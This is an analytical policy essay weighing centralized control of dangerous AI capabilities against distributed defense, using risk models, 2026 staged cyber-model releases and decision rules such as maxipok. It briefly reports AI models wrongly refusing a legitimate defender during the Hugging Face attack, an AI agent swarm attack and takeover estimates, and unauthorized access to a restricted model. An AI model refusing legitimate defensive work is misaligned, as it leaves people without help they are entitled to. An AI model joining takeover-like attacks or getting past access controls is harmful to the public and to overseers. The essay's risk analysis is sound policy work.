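In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, Adam Thierer made the case for free markets over public ownership. He was responding to proposals that included Senator Sanders's call for the government to own half of each large AI company. Thierer described markets as a process of discovery in which competing firms find out what works. He argued that officials who owned the companies would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He recommended general regulations and broad taxes instead. His argument supports distributed defense to the extent that competing firms find better defenses than a ministry would. It does not show that the rest of society could survive a firm's worst mistake, and Thierer's main concerns were innovation, competition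 and free speech.

### Answering the weakest-link argument

The weakest-link calculation in the previous section gives the chance that at least one holder misuses a capability. Supporters of distributed defense can accept that figure and still reject the conclusion, because a misuse that others contain is not a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that a holder misuses the capability and q the chance that everyone else then fails to contain it. If these are independent from one holder to the next, the chance of at least one uncontained misuse among n holders is

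1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

For 1,000 holders with p = 0.1 percent, the results are as follows.

| Chance that others fail to contain a misuse (q) | Chance of at least one uncontained misuse |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% |

Containing 99 misuses out of 100 therefore lowers the risk as much as making every holder 100 times less likely to commit one. Containment may be easier, since defenders can improve air filters and software without knowing who the next attacker is.

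Access affects both numbers. Suppose an agency cuts the number of holders from 1,000 to 100, but many defenders lose their tools and q rises from 1 to 20 percent. The chance of an uncontained misuse roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 percent. If q rises only to 5 percent, the chance falls to 0.5 percent. In general, spreading a capability to ten times as many equally trustworthy holders reduces the risk only if it makes containment failures more than ten times rarer, which is a demanding condition. Naam and Buterin give reasons to think that access helps defenders, but neither has measured how much.

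### When others can contain a breach

Buterin's 2025 essay describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. In the scenario, most buildings filter their air, and pocket devices can detect the new virus within a day of its identification. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The disease disappears in two months.

A simple model shows why 60 percent could be enough. Suppose that without defenses each infected person infects four others. Air filtering halves this to two. If 60 percent of infected people then stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Each round of infections is smaller than the last, and a single case leads to about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 infections in total, counting the first. A terrorist who infected one person in each of a hundred cities would cause about 500 infections. The outbreak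 is contained even though two in five infected people ignore the advice, so the weakest link does not decide the outcome.

Without the air filters, each case would infect an average of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 people, and the disease would spread. A germ that infected ten people per case would spread even with the filters working, unless more than 80 percent of infected people stayed at home. Infections that double every three days grow about fivefold in a week and a thousandfold in a month, so a vaccine that arrives after a month comes very late unless something else has slowed the spread. Most buildings today lack the filtering in Buterin's story. Someone designing a germ could also choose one that spreads through water or insects, which air filters do not stop.

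Containment in cybersecurity depends mostly on whether defenders fix a flaw before attackers exploit it again. When criminals break into one hospital through a software flaw, the vendor can publish a fix for other hospitals to install. If half of the hospitals that are still vulnerable install it each day, fewer than 1 percent remain vulnerable after a week. Attackers who need a week to exploit the flaw elsewhere will find few victims, those who need a day will find half of the hospitals vulnerable, and those who attack before the fix exists will find all of them vulnerable.

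A recent flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, came close to the worst case. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191*, a leak made the flaw public a day before the fix was ready, and much of the internet rushed to find a temporary solution. Mowshowitz expected many small websites would never recover. Owners with backups can usually rebuild a damaged website, but nobody can take back stolen medical records, or a dangerous model's file once a thief has published it. Defenders can then only contain what people do with the model.

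### What the case assumes

Distributed defense requires that any one breach do limited harm, so that enough defenders survive to respond. The strongest challenge to this condition comes from Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a summary of his lectures, reports his view that a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought the attack on Hugging Face went almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim at full control. This is one expert's judgment, and the attack did limited damage. But Naam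 said this kind of risk would change his mind, and some of the evidence for it now comes from an actual incident.

Harm must also be bounded in every field at once. Buterin listed three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. A strong defense in one field does not make up for a weak one in another, because an attacker can choose where to strike. The weakest-link problem therefore applies to the defenses even when it does not apply to the holders.

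Defenders must also fail separately. The PHP flaw exposed many websites at once because they shared a language.

Finally, defenders must adapt before attackers can use a dangerous capability widely. Buterin guessed that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do five years later. If that is right, defenders would have about five years after a developer first demonstrates the capability before almost anyone could use it at home, and less if someone stole the model. Software maintainers can repair a lot of code in five years, but cities would struggle to install good air filters in most of their buildings in that time.

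## The case for short-term central control while defenses spread

Companies and governments have some control over how much time defenders get. Under a middle position between the two cases, a company or government tries to give defenders more time by restricting a dangerous new capability for a limited period, giving it to defenders first, and letting the restriction lapse as the capability spreads anyway. In the notation of the previous section, this keeps n, the number of holders, small while defenders reduce q, the chance that they fail to contain a misuse.

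### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Training the best model gets more expensive over time, but once one developer reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner thinks that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later, much sooner than Buterin's five years. People can therefore see a dangerous capability coming before most attackers have it. She calls this interval the adaptation buffer.

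The buffer, or the time defenders have to prepare for a dangerous capability, starts when people can clearly forecast that capability, which may be before any model fully has it. It ends when the capability is widely available. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices make known pathogens, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already started. Developers can delay the end by keeping new models private for a while. Testers can make the buffer start earlier by spotting dangerous abilities sooner, for instance with trials of how much a model helps people make a bioweapon. A month of earlier warning gives defenders as much time as a month of delay, without taking anything away from legitimate users.

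Toner gave examples of what defenders should do in that time, but warned that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect and plan how the economy would recover from a large one. Software companies could build the newest models' abilities into common defensive tools before attackers get them. To prepare for engineered diseases, she suggested screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Much of this work doesn't need AI. A powerful model may help design a vaccine against a virus that a weaker model helped to make, but people still have to manufacture and administer the vaccine.

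A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controls on who develops AI and how it spreads become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. They urged governments to add a second approach, adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation in this sense lowers q while n stays fixed. For example, a hospital can keep backups so that a ransomware attack does less damage, however many criminals have the tools. Toner added a deadline for this work.

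### Why Toner rejects a permanent restriction

Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down model files and building safeguards into models. She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A rule about the frontier covers the most powerful systems at any given time, and those need clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of chips, which governments have some hope of finding. A rule about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, has to cover smaller and smaller computers as the cost of achieving that capability falls.

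Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent restriction would become more invasive and less effective every year. Bostrom was prepared to consider surveillance on that scale if civilization could not survive without it. Toner thinks such surveillance would fail anyway, so she would put the effort into defenses.

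Her argument shows that permanent restriction is a bad plan, but it does not show that adaptation will succeed, and she doesn't claim that it will. Critical infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul in time, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about our chances.

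She also limits the argument to misuse and is much less hopeful about adapting to a loss of control. Giving defenders a model first does little if the model causes harm before its developer releases it to anyone. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an unreleased model played a key role in July's attack on Hugging Face. Staged release must therefore be combined with controls inside the companies.

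### The staged releases of 2026

Anthropic tried the idea on a large scale in April. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defense and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage and a public report within 90 days.

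By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic chose organizations whose failure would harm many others, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

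Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public later that month. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes it as a version with guardrails that send questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which lacks some of those guardrails, to invited organizations.

OpenAI took a similar course in September with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It first gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to verified defenders in its Daybreak Blue program. The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but Forlini reports that OpenAI declined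 to name the companies. Other users were to get a version that refuses many cybersecurity requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model.

These restrictions can fail in different ways. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview entirely, so an outsider had to gain access to the model. A user of the public version of Astra already has access and only needs to get past its refusals.

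### If the restriction fails early

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview failed on its first day, April 7, when a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model. They kept using it regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Anthropic was investigating whether they had entered through a contractor's systems.

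Supporters of the middle position can accept that such leaks will happen, because a leak takes away only the rest of the planned restriction period. For example, if a company plans to restrict a model for a year and defenders repair a tenth of the remaining serious flaws each month, the flaws repaired before a leak stay repaired.

| Month in which the restriction fails | Flaws still open if defenders used the time | Flaws still open if they relied on the restriction |
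|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 66% | 100% |
| 8 | 43% | 100% |
| 12 | 28% | 100% |

If the model leaks after four months, defenders lose eight months of preparation, but the third of the flaws they have already fixed stay fixed. A permanent ban that everyone trusted could fail in its tenth year with every flaw still open. The restriction and the repairs are two layers of protection, and the repairs protect more the longer the restriction holds.

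But the two layers are not fully independent. AI can find flaws faster than people fix them, so participants accumulate lists of unrepaired flaws. A thief who stole both the model and such a list would get past the restriction and know where the defenses were weakest. Keeping the lists short and separate from the model would reduce that danger.

The repair rate in the table is invented, and the evidence suggests the real rate could be low. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 858 possible flaws in 41 open-source projects, for which developers had written 263 patches and maintainers had accepted 143. Only one finding in six had led to an accepted repair, although some may be false alarms and others may still be under review. Anthropic also identified checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve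 months. At the invented rate, 53 percent of the flaws would still be open after six months and 28 percent after twelve.

Restricting access can also slow the repairs it is meant to protect. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but as of June it had admitted about 200 organizations. The gain in the table holds only if the few with access can do enough of the repair work for everyone else.

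### Temporary controls that persist

Critics doubt that whoever controls access will give up that control. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken extraordinary measures, including an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nobody builds an apparatus like that to use it for only a few months, and the people who work in it have reasons to find new uses for it.

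One government control ended quickly. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared that users could bypass the safeguards. It lifted the order on June 30, but DW reports that Anthropic first had to accept conditions, including a duty to detect and address security risks, so some obligations outlasted the ban. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could also set an end date for these controls.

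The companies have loosened their own restrictions but not ended them. Since October, any security team has been able to apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and individuals can apply for the lowest. Anthropic can withdraw access, and it reviews new applicants for the highest level together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move to that level for current models without a new review. The program also covers future models, and its terms set no end date for vetting. In late November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page still limited that model to vetted organizations.

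Toner would reply that no single capability stays restricted for long, because cheaper models catch up. That answers the fear that the public will never get today's tools, but a company that restricts each new model in turn remains a permanent gatekeeper. The public also may not get the older capability from the same company. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can use, scores 81.3 percent on a test of rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. However, Opus 5.5 was tested with its safeguards off, and ordinary users cannot turn them off.

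A better reply is to decide at the start when the restriction will end. It could expire on a set date, or when a freely downloadable model reaches the same ability, unless several independent bodies agree to extend it. Once such a model exists, the restriction would mainly burden people who follow the rules. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

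### Dependence on the gatekeeper

Giving defenders early access can also make them dependent on whoever grants it. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. A single letter to Anthropic thus removed a tool from defenders around the world on the same day, and approved defenders began to regain Mythos 5 only two weeks later. Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the harm. A second supplier did not make defenders fully independent of the government, because OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the administration's request.

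Hugging Face encountered the problem during the July attack. According to Forlini, it tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. The safeguards had misclassified a defender as an attacker, and other defenders would probably have been refused similar requests. Hugging Face could continue because a developer outside the American programs had released a capable model without restrictions, and a stricter regime would try to prevent such releases.

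Whoever selects the recipients can also overlook a whole sector. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had underrepresented power, water, health care and communications. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the unauthorized forum users had Mythos Preview before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Such a mistake can cause many defenders to fail together, even if each runs its own security well.

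Supporters can reply that many organizations already depended on the early recipients. Millions rely on Linux and Microsoft's software, so a repair there protects everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to the model. The repair also keeps working if the recipient later loses access. Defenses that run on a restricted model stop working when access ends. One example is Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, which now uses Mythos 5.2. This favors using the buffer to produce repairs that outlast access, and having another tool ready for any defense that needs a model to run.

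Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over this work. That would reduce the power of one company, but a single body could still overlook a sector. Several bodies with separate lists would miss fewer defenders, though each additional list would give an attacker another chance to gain access.

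## Expected harm or the worst case as the measure

Anyone who prefers a central regime, even a temporary one, accepts a small chance of a very large failure in exchange for fewer small breaches. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how we weigh rare disasters against frequent minor breaches. The comparison below uses illustrative numbers to show how much this weighting matters.

### A worked comparison

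Suppose a central regime has a 0.2 percent chance of failing in any year, and if it fails, society loses everything, which is set at 1,000 units. The alternative is 100 separate defenders, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. Each failure causes a loss of 1 unit, but if all 100 fail together, the loss is 1,000 units instead of 100 because nobody is left to help the victims recover. As in the beta-factor model, a share β of each defender's failures comes from a cause that makes all of them fail.

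The center's expected yearly harm is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2.0 units. For the defenders, the shared cause occurs with probability 0.01β and causes 1,000 units of harm, which contributes 10β units. Their separate failures contribute 100 × 0.01 × (1 − β), or 1 − β, so their total expected harm is 1 + 9β units.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly harm | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Central regime | 2.0 | 0.20% |
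| Defenders, β = 0 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| Defenders, β = 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.10% |
| Defenders, β = 0.15 | 2.35 | 0.15% |
| Defenders, β = 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.20% |

The center has the lower expected harm once β exceeds one ninth, or about 0.11, but the defenders have the lower chance of total loss until β reaches 0.2. Between those values, the choice depends on whether the goal is to minimize expected harm or the chance of total loss. At β = 0.15, for example, the defenders are less likely to lose everything, but they also lose 0.85 units a year to ordinary breaches, which the center avoids.

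The result depends heavily on how much harm the defenders' failures cause when they happen together. If simultaneous failures merely add up to 100 units, the defenders' expected harm stays near 1.0 at every β, half the center's. If a joint failure causes 300 units, the center has the lower expected harm only when β is above 0.5. If it causes 200 units or less, at most twice the harm of the same failures spread over time, the center never has the lower expected harm.

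The center's own failure rate matters about as much. At 0.1 percent a year, its expected harm is 1.0, which is lower than the defenders' at any β above zero. At 0.5 percent, its expected harm is lower than theirs only when β is above 0.44.

### What each measure leaves out

Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, the paper multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly divides catastrophic losses into how often events occur and how much is lost in each.

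Expected harm ignores the spread of outcomes. Losing 2 units every year counts the same as losing 1,000 units once in 500 years on average, although a society could easily absorb the former and might not survive the latter. Expected harm is also hard to estimate when past events are few. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues could start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number. Expected harm is therefore easier to estimate for frequent, limited failures than for the rare ones that decide the comparison above.

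Another measure is the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate AI developers, define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A threshold ignores how far a loss exceeds it, so 51 deaths count the same as 51 million. It also ignores smaller losses, however many there are. Because SB-53 counts property damage from single incidents, twenty breaches that each cost $100 million would all fall below its threshold, even though they would do $2 billion in damage in total.

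The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking. If the defenders in the example fail independently, they have a 0.34 percent chance of losing at least 5 units in a year, compared with the center's 0.2 percent, but only about a 0.05 percent chance of losing at least 6.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, as a substitute for estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. These thresholds can help a company decide when to act, but they do not help a government choose between central control and separate defenders, because the capability is the same in both cases.

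In 2001 nearly all banks measured risk by "value at risk", which Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, described as the minimum loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1 percent. They objected that this number does not depend on how far losses in those cases exceed the minimum. In our example, the center loses nothing in four fifths of the worst 1 percent of years, so its minimum loss in those years is zero, and would still be zero if a failure caused a loss of a million units.

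Value at risk can also mislead people who add up the risks of separate parts. Suppose two defenders each have an independent 0.8 percent chance of failing in a year. Each one's value at risk at the 1 percent level is zero. But the chance that at least one fails is about 1.6 percent, so the pair's value at risk is the loss from one failure. A regulator who added up the defenders' reports would conclude that there was no risk.

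Acerbi and Tasche recommended expected shortfall instead, the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 1 percent of years, the center's expected shortfall is 200 units, because the center loses 1,000 units in a fifth of those years. The defenders' is about 4 units at β = 0, 104 at β = 0.1 and 203 at β = 0.2. The center has the lower expected shortfall once β exceeds about 0.197, almost the same break-even point as for the chance of total loss.

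Expected shortfall ignores everything outside the chosen fraction of cases, so the answer depends on the fraction. The average over the worst 100 percent of years is expected harm, with its break-even point of 0.11. The average over the worst 0.1 percent of years is 1,000 units for the center and also for the defenders at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, even though the defenders' chance of losing everything is twice as high at β = 0.2. Comparing only the worst possible outcomes, regardless of probability, always gives a tie, because the worst outcome is 1,000 units under both arrangements.

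### Time and permanence

At a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the center has about a 9.5 percent chance of failing at least once in fifty years. If the regime ends after five years, the chance is only about 1 percent. The defenders' chance of a total loss within fifty years is about 4.9 percent at β = 0.1 and about 9.5 percent, the same as the center's, at β = 0.2.

None of the measures so far distinguishes recoverable losses from permanent ones. Suppose that a recoverable total loss causes 1,000 units of harm once, while a permanent one causes 1,000 units in the year of the failure and in every later year. Over fifty years, the center's expected harm is 100 units if society always recovers. If the center's failure is permanent, the expected harm is about 2,470 units, because the center spends an average of about two and a half of the fifty years in a failed state.

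The break-even value of β then depends on which side's total loss is permanent.

| Whose total loss is permanent | β above which the center has the lower expected harm over fifty years |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.20 |
| Only the center's | none |
| Only the defenders' | 0.004 |

If the center's failure and the defenders' joint failure are both permanent, ordinary breaches hardly matter, and expected harm and the chance of total loss give nearly the same result. If only the center's failure is permanent, the defenders do better even when they always fail together, since they can rebuild each time. If only the defenders' joint failure is permanent, the center does better unless fewer than one in 250 of the defenders' failures are shared. The assumption about recovery therefore matters far more than the choice of measure.

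### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb for decisions in which a permanent loss is possible. Under this rule, people acting for the good of everyone should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

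If both total losses in the example are existential, someone following maxipok would ignore the ordinary breaches and choose the defenders as long as β is below 0.2. If only the defenders' joint failure is existential, they would choose the center at any β above zero.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, criticizes the rule with a case that resembles this dispute. In it, small terrorist groups have gained biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. This government would reduce this century's extinction risk from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of all future civilization by 5 percent.

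Suppose the future without the government is worth 1 if humanity survives. With a 1 percent risk of extinction, its expected value is 0.99. With the government, humanity is certain to survive, but the future is worth only 0.95. MacAskill and Assadi divide the difference of −0.04 into two parts. The government's "existential impact", the gain from making extinction less likely, is 0.01. Its "trajectory impact", the change in how good the future is if humanity survives, is −0.05. Maxipok is based only on the existential impact, so it leads to the wrong choice. The government would be worth forming only if it removed a risk of extinction greater than 5 percent.

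The 5 percent is invented, but the example shows that the comparison above left out any harm the center does in the years when it works. Suppose the center's restrictions do 0.8 units of harm a year through lost research, privacy and freedom. Its expected yearly harm would rise from 2.0 to 2.8, and the defenders would then do better on both measures as long as β stayed below 0.2.

Bostrom's reason for maxipok was that likely futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they do, partial damage hardly matters. Futures could divide this way if any decent civilization eventually reached nearly the best possible society, or if value had a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would come close to. But Bostrom acknowledged that his concept is less useful if many plausible futures fall in between.

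MacAskill and Assadi think there are many possible outcomes between the best and the worst. A permanent dictator could create almost any kind of society, depending on what he wanted, and he might never learn what is good or care about it. Different groups might also divide the resources of space, with some using their share well and others badly. They argue that since nobody knows which theory of value is right, we should not assume that the future is all or nothing.

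A reader's comment on Forethought's short summary, *Against Maxipok*, raises a more practical problem. Maxipok assumes we know what reduces existential risk, but some people want to reduce it by stopping or slowing AI, while others want to build safe AI before someone careless builds a dangerous one. Both groups can claim to be following the rule.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion without assuming that the future is all or nothing. His argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) applies to any risk with no known upper limit. He defined a distribution as having a "fat tail" if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse. Analysts can ignore outcomes beyond some point without changing the answer much if the tail is thin, but they may not be able to if it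 is fat.

In our example, the center's largest possible loss has so far been 1,000 units. Suppose there is also a 0.02 percent chance each year of losing 10,000 units, and a 0.002 percent chance of losing 100,000. Each of these adds 2.0 units to the expected harm, bringing the total to 6.0, and every further step of the same kind would add another 2.0 without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times rarer instead of ten times, the additions would be 0.2, 0.02 and so on, and the total would never exceed about 2.2. A century of records would probably contain none of the larger losses in either case, so we couldn't use it to determine which pattern was correct.

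Weitzman thought that fat tails result naturally from ignorance. If we know the average and spread of a bell curve, we can calculate that extreme outcomes are vanishingly rare. If we have to estimate the average and spread from a few observations, the true spread may be larger than we think, and we have to give extreme outcomes much more weight to allow for that. More data improves our estimates of ordinary outcomes, but we learn little from it about events that have never happened.

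Under Weitzman's assumptions, which include a strong aversion to risk, the expected benefit of slightly more consumption in the future becomes infinite. He called this the "dismal theorem". He did not take the infinity literally, and he avoided it by giving the survival of civilization a very large but finite value. In one of his numerical examples, people would still give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ended life.

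The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. He developed this reply in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem requires the harm from losing all consumption to be unlimited. Nordhaus pointed out that a society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit.

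Nordhaus distinguished problems in which the tail matters from those in which it matters so much that there is no best policy. His example is a rule about how far from a fault line people may build. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in a century might require 100 meters. As they consider rarer earthquakes, the required distance usually levels off, perhaps after some increase. Under the dismal theorem it would keep growing, from 200 meters to 400 to 1,000, so there would be no best distance.

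He then looked for evidence of such extreme tails. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, large falls in output per person were fairly common, especially in poor countries, but their frequency fell too quickly with size for the theorem to apply unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun". This evidence is more useful for national disasters than for global ones, because those countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive its aid, while a global catastrophe would leave nobody outside to help.

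Weitzman had already answered the 2009 version in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that economists can easily remove the infinity, for instance by assuming a largest possible loss, but the result is a large finite number that depends heavily on the limit they choose. The example above has the same problem, since the center's expected harm is 2.0, 4.0 or 6.0 depending on whether we stop at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 units.

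The two economists also disagreed about waiting. Weitzman accepted that "wait and see" can be sensible when people can reverse a mistake quickly, as with smog, which clears soon after the pollution stops. He thought it much riskier for carbon dioxide, because about 35 percent of any amount added is still in the air a century later. By the same reasoning, we could experiment with separate defenders if their breaches are easy to repair, and with central control if we could reliably abolish it later.

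Nordhaus also pointed out that the dismal theorem describes a danger but contains no policies, which matters more for choosing between arrangements. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their tail would not affect which policy is best, however terrible they were. Likewise, a catastrophe that is equally likely under central control and distributed defense adds the same expected harm to both, so only a difference between their tails can affect the choice.

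### Tyranny and extinction

Weitzman asked how we should compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed solutions, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Central control of AI is also a proposed solution with its own tail risk. Its supporters usually fear extinction, so the extreme outcome that matters to them is all the defenders failing together. Supporters of distributed defense are concerned with the capture of the central controller, because they fear permanent tyranny.

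Both sides can therefore appeal to the worst case, and maxipok does not favor either. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of potential, and MacAskill and Assadi count a global totalitarian regime that never ends as such a catastrophe. They also describe how a temporary dictatorship might become permanent. A dictator who seized power for ten years could use that time to find a way to stay for another twenty. In those twenty years he could gain artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work), which could then enforce his rule indefinitely.

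People who agree about all the probabilities may still disagree about how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. Suppose the center's only permanent failure is tyranny, with an annual chance of 0.2 percent, and the defenders' only permanent failure is extinction, with an annual chance of 0.01β. Someone who considers tyranny half as bad as extinction, and who ignores smaller losses, would choose the center once β exceeds 0.1. Someone who considers them equally bad would choose it once β exceeds 0.2. For someone who thinks endless oppression is worse than extinction, the threshold would be higher still.

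Real arrangements probably carry risks of both tyranny and extinction. Thieves could steal a dangerous capability from a central authority and kill everyone with it, and one of many competing developers could use its AI to take over a country. A full comparison needs the probability of each outcome under each arrangement, four in all. If both arrangements had tails as extreme as those in the dismal theorem, even these would not be enough, because both expected harms would be infinite and their difference would be undefined. With less extreme tails, the ranking depends on how often each arrangement fails, how likely its parts are to fail together, and whether people can recover.

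## Whether a central regime fails rarely, completely and for good

The comparison in the previous section treated the failure of a central regime as a single event with a fixed chance and a total loss. A real authority can fail in at least five ways. Someone can steal the capability it guards or take over the authority itself. Its officials can abuse their powers. Its service can stop working, or it can overlook a way for others to get the capability. The description "rare, complete and permanent" fits some of these failures well and others poorly.

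### Five ways for the center to fail

The theft of an AI authority's model weights, the file of numbers that training produces, would be a permanent failure but not necessarily a complete one. The authority could not get the stolen copy back or check that the thief had deleted it. It would lose its monopoly, leaving the world roughly where supporters of distributed defense expected it to be anyway, with several holders and many defenders trying to contain misuse. There would be two holders if a foreign intelligence service kept the copy to itself, and perhaps thousands if the thief published it. The authority could still use its own copy to help defenders find and repair flaws.

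Capture of a central authority can be total. Whoever takes it over gets its AI capability, its inspectors, its power to refuse licenses and its list of everyone who might build a rival system. Only someone with power that the authority does not control can undo this. In a milder form of capture, licensed companies gain so much influence over a regulator that it approves whatever they submit. A legislature can usually reverse that by replacing the officials.

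In abuse, unlike capture, the rightful officials stay in place and use their powers for their own ends. Outsiders may take a long time to notice, because nothing breaks and nobody new arrives. Spying on a few political opponents is a limited harm that courts can stop. If the officials use what they learn to get rid of the courts, the result is the same as capture.

An outage, such as the one in June when Anthropic switched off two models, is complete but temporary. The harm it causes may still be permanent, for example if a patient dies while a hospital's computers are down.

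A simple error usually causes only part of the regime to fail. An authority that licenses only training runs above a certain size will miss a developer who trains an equally capable model with less computing power. The other rules still work, and the authority can lower its threshold once it learns of the gap. But if the developer has already published the model, the authority is in the same position as if a thief had published a stolen one.

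Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five failures has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is 4.9 percent in a year and about 40 percent in ten years, while the chance of capture in ten years is 9.6 percent. Whether the regime fails often or fairly rarely therefore depends on which failures we count. Only capture and the worst abuses are likely to be both complete and permanent.

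### Whether a single project would fail rarely

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the fullest discussion of how often a central project would fail. It compares several Western companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a single project that absorbs them all. The single project would be less central than a worldwide regime, because China would still have its own projects, but many of the same considerations apply.

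A single project has fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would be bigger than any one company and could spend more on security, and it would probably work closely enough with the US government to get its best protection. Hadshar and Davidson think its model would be harder to steal if nothing else changed.

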